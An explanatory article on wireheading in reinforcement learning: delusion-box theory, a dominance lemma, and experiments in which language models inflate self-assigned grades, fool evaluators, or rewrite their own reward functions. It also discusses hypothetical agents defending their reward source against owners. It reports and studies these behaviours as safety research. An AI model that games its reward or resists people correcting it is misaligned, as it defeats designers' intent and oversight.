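# Wireheading and self-destruction in pure reinforcement learning agents

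## Reinforcement learners and the ways they can reach their own reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a stream of numerical scores for its behaviour. The program tries different actions and gradually favours those that tend to be followed by high scores, so the designer does not have to specify the right action for every situation. Such programs have learned to play Go and control robots.

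The scores stand in for what the designer wanted, and some physical mechanism has to produce and deliver them. A capable enough program might interfere with that mechanism and obtain high scores without doing the work. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes. They disagree about what the program would do next. It might defend its source of reward against anyone who could interfere, or it might lose any basis for choosing one action over another and be destroyed because it fails to protect itself. Some researchers doubt that trained programs would pursue the score at all.

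### The agent, its reward and its estimates

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation and a number, called the reward signal, and then takes an action, which affects the next observation and reward. The reward function is the rule or mechanism that computes the reward signal. In a video game it can be one line of code that reads the score. For a household robot whose owner presses a button when it has washed a dish, the reward function is a longer chain that consists of the owner's judgement, a finger, a switch, a wire, and code that turns a voltage into a 1 or a 0.

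A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. To compare policies the agent needs to weigh rewards that arrive at different times, and the usual device is a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose that washing a dish takes two steps and that the owner presses the button at the end of the second. The rewards are then 0, 1, 0, 1, …. With γ = 0.9, the value of washing dishes forever is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. If the robot instead spends two steps taping the button down, it receives no reward during those steps and a 1 at every step afterward. That policy is worth 0.9² / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1, so a robot that compared the two by value alone would tape the button. With γ = 0.5, washing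 is worth more, at 0.67 against 0.5 for taping. The two are equal at a γ of about 0.62. The values for taping are correct only if the tape holds and nobody removes it, and much of the argument is about whether those conditions would be met.

How would the robot come by such figures? A model-free learner has no picture of how its environment works. It keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation and corrects that estimate after the fact. In the common method called Q-learning the correction is

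new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate),

where α sets the size of the correction. If all the estimates start at 0 and α is 0.1, the first press of the button moves the estimate for finishing a dish from 0 to 0.1. The robot learns nothing about tape until it has taped the button at least once, by accident or in the course of random exploration.

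A model-based planner uses a model of what each action leads to, including rewards, to search through possible sequences of actions before taking any of them. Such a robot could work out that tape on the button would produce a run of 1s without ever having touched the tape. The border between the two designs is blurry, since many systems combine them and a stored value estimate is already a crude prediction. The distinction still matters for wireheading, because a model-free learner has to stumble on the shortcut before it can learn to use it.

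Much of the theory concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximizing planner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, drops those that conflict with its history, and gives each remaining program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this weighted mixture. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments, although AIXI is itself uncomputable. The study calls such agents "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment and only exchange inputs and outputs with it. As a result, they tend not to model themselves. According to *Asymptotically Unambitious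 Artificial General Intelligence*, nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, because it eventually degenerates into wireheading, or hijacking its reward. This result goes back to Ring and Orseau's 2011 model of a "delusion box" through which an agent rewrites its own inputs.

### What "pure" and "wireheading" mean

Here, a pure reinforcement learner is an agent that judges actions only by the reward signal it expects to receive, whatever mechanism produces that signal at the time. A robot that predicted the results of each plan and scored them with its current reward function, as a stand-in for clean dishes, would not be a pure reinforcement learner. It would give a low score to a future with a taped button and a full sink.

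The word "pure" is also used to describe how a system was trained. *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment* uses "pure RL" for successes such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which learned by playing against itself rather than from records of human games. According to the paper, these successes came in domains where exploiting the reward was hardly a concern, because it is easy to make a game that the player cannot hack. A system that learned from reward alone may still choose its actions by some other standard, and whether it does is an empirical question.

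The definition also assumes that the reward reaches the agent as an input. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* treats the case where the agent has to pursue a reward it never observes. That problem is not learnable without certain assumptions about the reward function. The button robot's problem is easier because it receives its reward as an input, but that input is also something it can tamper with.

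Wireheading means raising the reward signal by interfering with how it is produced or delivered, instead of by doing the task. Reward hacking is the broader class and includes every way of scoring high without doing what the designer intended. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game collected a high reward by driving in circles, making no progress along the track and losing the race. The scoring mechanism was working and the agent had not tampered with it, but the designers had chosen a reward function that rewarded the wrong behavior. The dish-washing robot would do something similar if it hid the dirty plates in a cupboard and the owner, seeing an empty sink, pressed the button.

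Reward hacking is hard to distinguish from wireheading when the robot acts on its owner. If the robot misleads her, it exploits a mechanism that works as built, so this is ordinary reward hacking. If it grabs her hand and pushes her finger onto the button, it has taken over part of the mechanism. Flattery, threats and bribes fall somewhere between. These cases matter little to the argument about self-destruction, which concerns agents that have bypassed the human entirely.

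### Five places to intervene

Between the owner's judgement and the robot's choice of action there are several points at which the robot could step in. Going from the outside inwards:

| Place | What the robot does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The button or sensor | Tapes the button down, or presses it with its own arm | The reward is 1 at every step while the tape holds |
| The signal on its way in | Solders together the wires behind the button | The reward is 1 at every step, with or without the tape |
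| The reward function | Rewrites the code to return the largest number the machine can store | The reward sits at its maximum whatever the wire carries |
| The stored values | Overwrites its value estimates with those that endless reward would leave behind | The estimates rise, though the reward signal need not |
| The clock | Alters the counter that marks off one step from the next | Reward no longer depends on the passage of ordinary time |

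The first two interventions, tape and a soldered wire, give no more reward per step than an ordinary button press, though the wire is harder to undo. Rewriting the reward function can also increase the reward per step. On a machine that stores rewards as signed 32-bit integers, the maximum is 2,147,483,647, so one step after the rewrite can give as much reward as about two billion presses worth 1 each. A pure reinforcement learner that foresaw this would have a strong reason to tamper with the reward function rather than just the button. If the code that receives the reward caps it at 1, tampering beyond the button only makes the reward more reliable.

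Tampering with the stored values is not strictly wireheading, because the robot that overwrites its estimates changes what it predicts and need not receive any extra reward. A planner that cared about the reward signal and understood its own workings would have no reason to do this, but a cruder agent that treats a high estimate as its goal might. An agent could also tamper with its clock, since value is a sum over steps and a step is whatever the agent's machinery counts as one. If it controlled the counter, it could in principle pack a very long run of rewards into a short stretch of outside time, and then have little to gain from the years that follow.

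### The claim that pure reinforcement learners destroy themselves

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company that Shane Legg had founded with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and the purchase prompted some public worry. *Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), a blog post of 28 January, discussed reports that DeepMind had asked Google to set up an ethics board. By 27 January, someone had responded to the news with a post titled *Google may be trying to take over the world* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. The claim about self-destruction comes from the comments under that post. The commenters made two opposite predictions and named most of the factors that decide between them, but the exchange was informal and nobody offered a proof or an experiment.

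The exchange grew out of a disagreement about what a trained system ends up pursuing. One commenter pointed out that people do not seem to maximize their own reward signal. They pursue values that past rewards instilled in them, and will even punish themselves to keep to those values. An AI rewarded by a human pressing a button might develop in a similar way. It would spend a long time learning what makes the human press the button, then use that model of human approval to score its plans. The commenter allowed for one failure, a sort of overfitting, in which the system pursues the reward directly. A stupid system would press the button itself, a smarter one would solder the wires, and a really clever one would alter its own memory and processor to reach eternal bliss in a finite time.

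The reply was that this failure is what makes the agent dangerous. A smart enough agent would work out that its reward comes from the physical pressing of the button and not from the human's intention, and would get a robotic arm or a gullible janitor to tape the button down. A rational agent would then stop anyone from removing the tape, since every person who might reach the button is a risk to its future reward.

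The first of two objections concerned time. An agent that has bypassed the button gains nothing by protecting the tape, and if it has also bypassed whatever ties reward to time, it gains nothing by protecting its future self. Building defences looked like a poor plan by comparison, because an asteroid might hit before the agent had finished them. The defender of the tape scenario then gave way and concluded that rogue reinforcement learners are "dead easy to kill".

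The second objection concerned planning. Taping down a button, or doing the equivalent in software, leaves the agent able to evaluate expected presses. But if the agent changes its reward function to return the largest possible number on every input, all actions score the same and it has no way to rank them. The commenter summarized this as "No reward gradient, no planning". The comment also equated the reward function with the planning system itself. This overstates the case, at least for model-based agents, whose predictive model and search procedure are separate and could keep running on a flat reward. The search would just have no reason to end in one plan rather than another. As a precedent, the comment cited EURISKO, an early program that revised its own problem-solving rules. Early versions "allegedly" had the same problem until the maintainer prevented the program from modifying its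 reward function. The comment gave no source for this story, so it is weak evidence.

Another participant said that a self-model, meaning the agent's representation of its own body, program and future choices, might or might not save the agent, depending on how it plans and how its planning handles discounting and uncertainty. The reply was that a self-model can help only before the agent fixes its reward at the maximum. After that, the agent cannot plan, however well it understood itself before.

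One participant concluded from this that pure reinforcement learning falls into a "self-destructive bliss-out attractor", a state into which a system tends to slide and from which it does not return. The same participant added that natural selection would quickly have removed any animal built this way, which might explain why animals have more complicated values. Another was less sure, since heroin addicts exist and most natural agents are bad at hacking their own rewards, have several reward channels, and foresee future rewards only imperfectly.

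"Bliss" in this phrase means a reward signal at its maximum and does not imply that the agent feels anything. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that present-day artificial reinforcement learners have a very small but nonzero ethical importance. The argument about self-destruction does not depend on whether these agents have experiences that count morally.

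Put as a chain of premises, the claim in *Google may be trying to take over the world* runs as follows.

1. The agent is a pure reinforcement learner: it ranks actions by the reward signal it expects and by nothing else.
2. The agent is able to discover that it can set this signal, and it expects more reward from doing so than from its task.
3. It does not stop at the button or the wire, but goes on to alter the reward function, the stored values or the clock.
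4. After that its reward is constant, at the same maximum whatever it does.
5. An agent with constant reward has no basis for preferring one action to another, and so it stops planning.
6. An agent that has stopped planning does nothing to protect itself, and sooner or later something destroys it.
7. Beforehand, the agent either fails to foresee this end or foresees it and tampers anyway.

Those who expect the agent to guard its tape can accept that it will seize the signal and that constant reward leaves nothing to plan for, but they must hold that it prepares beforehand. A robot could build a fortress with automatic defences before rewriting its reward function. It may lose all basis for choice once the rewrite takes effect, but the fortress will still be standing, and people outside will be no better off than if the robot had gone on planning. Whether a robot would do this depends on what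 it expects to lose by being destroyed. If it gives weight to rewards a century away and understands that it will receive none once destroyed, the defences may well be worth building first. With γ = 0.5, however, a reward only ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of one now.

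## Why a reward maximizer takes control of its reward signal

A pure reinforcement learner has no reason to refuse a shortcut to its reward, but it may be unsure whether the shortcut is worth taking. Before the dish-washing robot tapes its button down, it has to estimate whether the tape will work and how much reward it would get by washing instead. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out how confident an agent must be before the shortcut is clearly the better choice. Their delusion box represents any means an agent could use to control its own inputs.

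### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, which contains the task, and a box between this environment and the agent. Each time step runs as follows.

1. The agent sends out an action with two parts: an ordinary action for the inner environment and a short program for the box.
2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1.
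3. The box runs the agent's program on that observation.
4. The agent receives the program's output in place of the original observation.

At the start, the program returns its input unchanged, so the box has no effect. A reinforcement learner can replace this program with one that copies the observation and sets the reward to 1. The agent then gets the maximum reward at every step and still sees the rest of the world accurately. This is like soldering the wires behind the button, except that the agent can undo the change at any step.

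The agent does not know in advance that it has such a box. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of what using the box is worth with a high estimate of what abstaining is worth:

- Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step, even if the agent gets nothing at all when there is no box.
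- Abstaining is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1 per step, even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box.

Using the box is therefore better whenever P > Pr + 1 − P. Moving the terms with P to one side gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

| Expected reward without the box (r) | Gain per step if the box works (1 − r) | Probability needed | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
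| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |

An agent that already receives high reward needs more confidence because it has less to gain. The condition is equivalent to P(1 − r) > 1 − P, where the left side is the expected gain and the right side is the largest possible expected loss. If the box works, an agent that receives no reward gains a full point per step, while one that receives 0.9 gains only a tenth of a point. Both could lose up to a full point per step if they are wrong. As r approaches 1, so does the threshold, because an agent that already receives the maximum reward cannot improve on it.

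The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a real agent might tamper much earlier. If the agent expected to earn r whether or not the box existed, and nothing from a failed attempt, it would use the box as soon as P exceeded r. For an agent that earns 0.5, this lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5. If a failed attempt didn't reduce the agent's reward, any P above zero would be enough. A high ordinary reward therefore only delays tampering, provided that the evidence for the box keeps growing.

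That proviso is a weak point, because Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as the argument needs. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that these are not complete proofs, although the reasoning applies to agents with any prior beliefs and not just to AIXI. An agent may also never explore enough. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built software that runs approximations of AIXI in small grid worlds, and gave one agent a strong prior belief that the squares next to it were traps. The agent expected to lose 5 points per step forever in a trap but only 1 per step by waiting, so it stayed in its corner for the whole run, even though there were no traps. It would not have found a delusion box on the next square either.

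### Goals, predictions and knowledge

Ring and Orseau make the same comparison for three other designs. All four agents plan the same way and differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Total reward over a fixed number of coming steps | Sets the reward to 1 and leaves the rest of the observation alone |
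| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged from its observations, as early as possible | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Replaces its inputs with an easy sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many candidate environments as it can by a set future step | Avoids constant use |

The goal-seeker halves the value of success for each step of delay. If three faked observations count as success and actually reaching the goal takes eight steps, the box is worth at least P × 2⁻³ and honest effort at most 2⁻⁸. The agent therefore prefers the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁵, or about 3%. The box loses this advantage if reaching the goal takes as few steps as faking it.

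The argument for the prediction-seeker depends on how many mistakes the agent makes while learning. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the weight the agent gives to environments that still fit its history, so an environment with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can take about a thousand errors to learn. The agent needs far fewer errors to learn that it is in some environment with a box, because all such environments together have more weight than the true one alone. Once it is convinced of this, it can program the box to output a constant and never make another mistake.

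The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker both blind themselves when they use the delusion box. The reinforcement learner can still see the world, which affects whether it can protect itself afterward. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can alter the agent's code, the reinforcement learner behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the box is precisely analogous to the original rat experiments only for the reinforcement learner. The other agents have no reward signal, so calling their behavior wireheading extends the term.

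The knowledge-seeker has the opposite aim to the prediction-seeker. It wants a history that its prior beliefs made unlikely, because such a history rules out many environments. Output from its own program is of little use for this, because every environment that contains a box would have returned the same output. Observations of the inner environment can help the agent tell these environments apart, but constant use of the box would block them. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an idealized knowledge-seeker that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Their conclusion allows for occasional use of the box.

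This conclusion fails if the box can generate noise, so *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) requires that the box's program be unable to produce all observations at random with equal probability. Otherwise the agent could flood itself with improbable inputs and count them as knowledge. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) therefore distinguishes agents that seek entropy, or unpredictable inputs, from agents that seek information, meaning a change in their beliefs about which environment they are in. Random noise distracts entropy-seekers from telling environments apart.

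Aslanides showed the difference by placing a noisy square beside the agent's starting position. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, while an information-seeking agent ignored it and explored normally. The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent is an entropy-seeker, so it resists the box only if the box contains no randomness.

Hibbard also considers the knowledge-seeker too specialized to be a general remedy, since designers want agents that do more than learn. He proposes agents that first learn a model of the world and then compute what they value from that model instead of from their inputs. He gives two examples in which such agents leave the box alone, but no general proof. These agents are not pure reinforcement learners under the definition used here.

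### The dominance lemma

Ring and Orseau's agent has to weigh a box that may not exist. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, remove that doubt and prove a stronger result. Their agent receives a reward that depends only on what it observes, while its designer cares about the actual state of the world. Task actions, such as washing a dish, affect observations only by changing the world. A tampering action affects the observation directly. With all rewards between 0 and 1, they assume that:

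- the tampering action has an expected reward of 1 in every situation;
- every task action has an expected reward of at most b, where b is less than 1;
- the tampering action is available in every situation.

It follows that tampering is better than any task action, in every situation and for every discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. An agent that tampers at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No reward is larger than 1, so this is the most that any policy can collect from any situation. An agent that performs one task action and then acts optimally gets at most b immediately and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterward. If it tampers first instead, it gets 1 immediately and γ/(1 − γ) afterward. Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − b, which is greater than zero.

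With γ = 0.9 and b = 0.8, tampering from the start is worth 10. Delaying it by one step is worth at most 9.8, and working forever is worth at most 8.

The discount factor does not affect the 1 − b margin because, whatever the agent chooses now, it can still tamper later for the maximum reward. This assumes that tampering gives the maximum reward from the first step. The button robot's taping takes two unrewarded steps, which is why it did better to wash dishes at γ = 0.5.

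The same assumption fails if tampering is less reliable. If each attempt gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 70% and otherwise 0, its expected reward is 0.7, and an agent that can get 0.8 by working should work. The argument also depends on the limit on the reward for working. If the robot could get the full reward of 1 at every step by washing dishes, tampering would at best match that.

Lasting consequences make the biggest difference. Suppose that work gives a reward of 0.8 at every step, while tampering gives a reward of 1 once, after which the owner notices and disconnects the button for good, so every later reward is 0. With γ = 0.9, tampering is worth 1 and working forever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Work is better as long as 0.8/(1 − γ) is greater than 1, which holds for any γ above 0.2. The lemma is still true, but it does not apply here, because tampering no longer gives 1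 in every situation. The agent would still tamper if it had no later rewards to lose. If it knew that its rewards would end after 100 steps in any case, its best plan would be to work for 99 steps and tamper on the last.

A limited payoff does not guarantee that a trained agent will learn the better course, however. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in a small game in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earned reward for reaching the goal and for reducing three numerical "needs" that grew over time. An extra action reset all three needs to zero. The total reward from relieving needs could never exceed their starting level, 0.75, because any further relief had to follow an equal rise, which reduced the agent's reward. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route that solved the game earned more than any that did not. When the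 reset was available, the best of the routes he compared used it once or twice and still reached the goal.

Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agents learned to solve the game in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second game, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without it and 0 of 20 with it. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in every run. The agents that failed ended up choosing actions almost at random, so the reset action is better described as disrupting their learning than as giving them a superior shortcut. Calculations of the best policy, including the dominance lemma, therefore cannot by themselves predict what a trained agent will do.

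### Language models that grade themselves

The lemma's assumptions hold almost by construction when a language model sets its own reward. In Africa and Ting's experiment, the model wrote an answer and then graded it from 0 to 1. The model can always choose a grade of 1, which gives it the maximum reward if the grade is the reward.

They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Software scored the summaries by their overlap with a reference text. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

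- Control: the reward was the true score, and the model gave no grade.
- Honest: the model graded itself, but the reward was still the true score.
- Selfgrade: the reward was the model's own grade.

With Llama on summarization, Selfgrade training raised the reward to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Accuracy was therefore low even without tampering, so a fair measure of the damage is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions (0.20 versus 0.05), not the gap between reward and accuracy under Selfgrade (0.95 versus 0.05).

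Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the Honest condition, grades had no effect on reward, so there was nothing to gain from inflating them. Inflation on summarization was still about 0.55 in this condition, compared with about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition. More than half of the Selfgrade inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and linking grades to reward added about 0.37. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative. Selfgrade inflation on film reviews was about 0.20.

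The models did not always give up the task. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. This is consistent with the lemma, since a model that can submit a good answer and a perfect grade together gets the same reward whether or not it does the work. The reward therefore gave Mistral no incentive to stay accurate.

Training makes high grades more likely because high rewards follow them. This does not require the model to understand how the grade becomes a reward, or to plan for it. It also does not establish whether trained systems aim at reward.

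Reward and accuracy also diverged in other self-training experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. When a model evaluated itself, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed late in training while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Adding true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model learned to answer consistently whether or not it was right, and its accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. The shortcut was harder to find in these experiments, because the models had to discover which answers would score well, whereas Africa and Ting's only had to write a high number. Both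 cases are closer to ordinary reward hacking, since the scoring worked as designed.

### Planners in grid worlds

Earlier demonstrations used planners, which are closer to the agents in the theory. In the Aslanides software, an agent searches a grid for a dispenser that gives 100 points at random intervals, and it loses 1 point with each move. In one version, a blue square permanently replaces the agent's rewards with the largest integer that JavaScript can safely represent, about 10¹⁶. The agent, which could plan six steps ahead, looked for the dispenser until the blue square came within six steps, then went straight to the square. Afterward, in Aslanides's words, "every action is bliss", and the agent stopped pursuing anything useful.

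One reward of 10¹⁶ equals a hundred trillion rewards from the dispenser, so almost any agent that foresaw the effect would choose the blue square. The demonstration therefore mostly tests whether the planner looks far enough ahead. It does not test Ring and Orseau's threshold, where the gain from tampering can be as small as a tenth of a point.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) uses an extended version of the software to show that an agent's incentive to fake its observations depends on how its reward is computed. An agent whose reward is computed from its observations can increase it by faking them, but an agent whose reward comes directly from the state of the world has no reason to, because faking observations leaves its reward unchanged. The paper also considers agents whose reward depends on their beliefs. These agents might edit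 their beliefs or the routine that updates them.

Majha and colleagues simulated the original blue square, which replaces the reward signal, and three variants. The first variant replaced the reward function, the second made the agent see high-reward squares all around it wherever it went, and the third changed the rule that turns the state of the world into observations. They did not simulate tampering with beliefs. On grids from 7 to 20 squares wide, agents with limited computing power did not always notice the opportunity to tamper, but agents with a long enough planning horizon consistently took it. The paper does not give success rates, so these results illustrate the theory but do not measure how often tampering occurs.

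### Small models and built-in shortcuts

In the self-grading and grid-world experiments, the researchers supplied the shortcut, and the agent could use it by writing a number or stepping on a square. The results show what an agent does when tampering is easy and effective, but not whether it would find or build a shortcut that nobody had supplied. Ring and Orseau cover that step by assuming that P is high enough. The agents also didn't have to plan around an owner who might discover the tampering and reverse it, so the experiments give no evidence about whether they would defend the shortcut.

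These results may not hold for larger models. Africa and Ting's two models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they note that larger models might resist inflating their grades or might inflate them more subtly. A larger model might also inflate its grades even when the grades do not affect its reward, if it expected them to influence whether people deploy it.

Scores alone may not show why a model behaved as it did. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) puts language models in text versions of small safety tests, where the reward the model observes can differ from a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one test, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score for not resisting a shutdown, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown square for an item to collect and walked onto it. A model could likewise step onto a tampering square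 without knowing that the square controls its reward.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, which they had never been trained to do, in less than 1% of trials. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviews the experiment, calls the evidence on reward hacking a weak positive signal, partly because models may never encounter such a series of tasks outside the laboratory.

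## What happens to planning and learning when reward becomes constant

The claim that an agent will destroy itself once it controls its reward signal depends on two further steps: the reward must become constant, and a constant reward must leave the agent unable to plan. The LessWrong commenter who wrote "No reward gradient, no planning" treated the second step as obvious, but it is about half right. A constant reward removes every reason to prefer one action to another, but most agents would keep acting, and what they did would depend on their design.

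A reward that looks constant may also depend on the agent keeping its shortcut in place. The robot with the taped button receives a 1 at every step, but only while the tape holds. With γ = 0.9, keeping the tape is worth 10. If the owner removes it after one more step and the robot goes back to washing dishes, its future is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.74, or about 5.27. The robot can compare these two numbers and act on the difference. Similarly, if an agent has set its delusion box to return a reward of 1, all its ordinary actions have equal value, but keeping the box's program is still worth more than removing it. Such agents can still compare futures, although most of the comparisons left to them concern the shortcut.

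The slogan applies to a different agent, one whose reward function returns the same number for every input it could receive.

### Why every action gets the same value

Let c be that number. Whatever the agent does now and later, it receives c at every step, so the value of any action in any situation is

c + γc + γ²c + γ³c + … = c/(1 − γ).

With a constant reward c = 1 and a discount factor γ = 0.9, every value is 10. A Q-learning agent whose estimates have reached 10 also stops changing them, because its prediction error is zero. It receives 1, expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the next situation onward, and had estimated 10, so the error is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0.

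The tie comes from the reward being constant, not from discounting or from the reward being high. An agent that adds up its next 100 rewards without discounting gets 100 for every plan if its reward is fixed at 1. If its reward is stuck at 0, every action has a value of 0 and the agent is equally unable to choose. Fixing the reward at its maximum also makes every policy optimal. *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions*, from a Stanford reinforcement learning course, contains a proof that no policy can be worth more than R/(1 − γ) when no single reward exceeds R. An agent that fixes its reward at R reaches this limit with every policy, including driving into a wall for as long as the robot lasts.

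Replacing all rewards with a constant is different from adding a constant to them. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) shows that adding c to every reward raises every optimal action value by c/(1 − γ). If the robot's owner adds 5 to each reward, the value of washing dishes rises from 4.74 to 54.74 and the value of idling rises from 0 to 50. The gap is still 4.74, so the robot should still wash the dishes.

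De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, write the value of a situation as the sum of three terms: the average reward divided by 1 − γ, the amount by which coming rewards exceed or fall short of that average, and an error term that vanishes as γ approaches 1. The first term is the same in every situation, so only the other two can make one situation better than another. Adding a constant to the rewards changes only the first term, while replacing the rewards with a constant sets the other two to zero, so every situation has the same value.

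### What different agents do with equal values

The planner still searches, but every plan scores 10, so it needs a way to break the tie. It may turn left forever if its code takes the first action on the list, or wander if its code picks at random. Neither rule depends on whether the agent survives. A rule such as "keep the current plan unless another scores higher" would make the agent finish whatever it had started.

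The effect on planning may also be delayed. A planner that learned its reward model from experience will keep predicting the old rewards, and planning around them, until it has seen enough of the new ones.

A value learner tends to keep taking the action it preferred before its reward became constant. Suppose it faces one recurring situation and estimates action A at 5 and action B at 4, with a step size α of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, when its reward jumps to a constant 1. It takes A, and its prediction error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5, so its estimate for A rises to 5.05. If the agent never explores, it will take A forever. Its estimate for A will climb towards 10, while its estimate for B will stay at 4 because it never tries B. If the agent explores, its estimate for B also rises and may overtake its estimate for A before both settle near 10.

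This outcome depends on the reward being high. If the reward sticks at 0 instead, each use of A lowers its estimate by 1%. After 23 uses, A's estimate drops below 4 and the agent switches to B. B's estimate then falls too, and the agent alternates between them as both decline. So a reward stuck at its maximum tends to preserve habits, while one stuck at its minimum tends to break them up, even though the final values are tied in both cases. An agent with its reward stuck at the maximum could therefore keep guarding the tape out of habit after it no longer has any reason to.

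A policy-gradient learner directly adjusts the probability of each action according to the action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the learner expected. If reward is constant and the learner's expectations are accurate, all advantages are zero and the probabilities stop changing. In practice the expectations are never quite accurate, and the small errors make the policy drift. Some learners also normalize advantages by dividing them by their spread within each batch of experience. When that spread comes entirely from estimation error, normalization enlarges the error to the size of a real signal.

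Many policy-gradient learners include an entropy bonus, a small term that favors unpredictable actions to encourage exploration. Normally the task reward outweighs it. When the reward is constant, only the bonus still pushes the policy consistently in one direction, towards choosing all actions equally often. This kind of learner comes closest to the "lobotomized" agent of the slogan, but because of the entropy bonus rather than the reward.

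All three learners and planners need a reward that keeps changing or providing information. A system whose policy is fixed after training, and which does not use its reward to choose actions, would behave the same if the reward became constant.

### Very large rewards and rounding

An agent can lose its preferences even when its reward isn't strictly constant, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose the robot adds two billion to every reward and still earns 1 for each clean dish. In exact arithmetic, washing is still worth 4.74 more than idling. But the values are now around 20 billion, and in the common 32-bit floating-point format, adjacent numbers of that size are 2,048 apart. The values of washing and idling round to the same number, so the robot can't tell which is better. In the 64-bit format, the spacing is about four millionths and the preference survives,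 unless the agent is so patient that its values grow many millions of times larger.

Learning suffers even before rounding becomes a problem. De Asis and colleagues study reward centering, in which the learner subtracts its running estimate of the average reward from each reward. They compare this to starting the value estimates at their average, so that each one has to change less. Without centering, a learner that starts from 0 would have to raise each value estimate by about 20 billion before a difference of 4.74 could show.

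Rounding hides only small differences, though. In the same 32-bit format, a one-in-a-million chance of losing the whole stream of reward lowers the robot's expected return by about 18,000, which is well above the spacing between adjacent representable numbers. An agent in this state could ignore dishes and still respond to threats.

### When some actions end the reward

The most important exception to the tie between actions is an action that could end the rewards. The formula c/(1 − γ) assumes that the rewards continue forever whatever the agent does. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, an action that ends them after the current step is worth 1, while one that lets them continue is worth 10. An action with a 1% chance of ending them is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 10 = 9.91, so even a small risk breaks the tie.

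De Asis and colleagues describe the same effect in episodic problems, where a run can end. Adding a large enough constant to every reward makes the agent prolong the run, and subtracting one makes it finish as fast as it can. This happens because an ended run is equivalent to an endless loop with zero reward. The level of the constant therefore matters here, though it did not before. With c = 1, carrying on is worth 10 and ending is worth 1, so the agent should carry on. With c = −1, those values become −10 and −1, so it should end the run at once. With c = 0, it has no preference.

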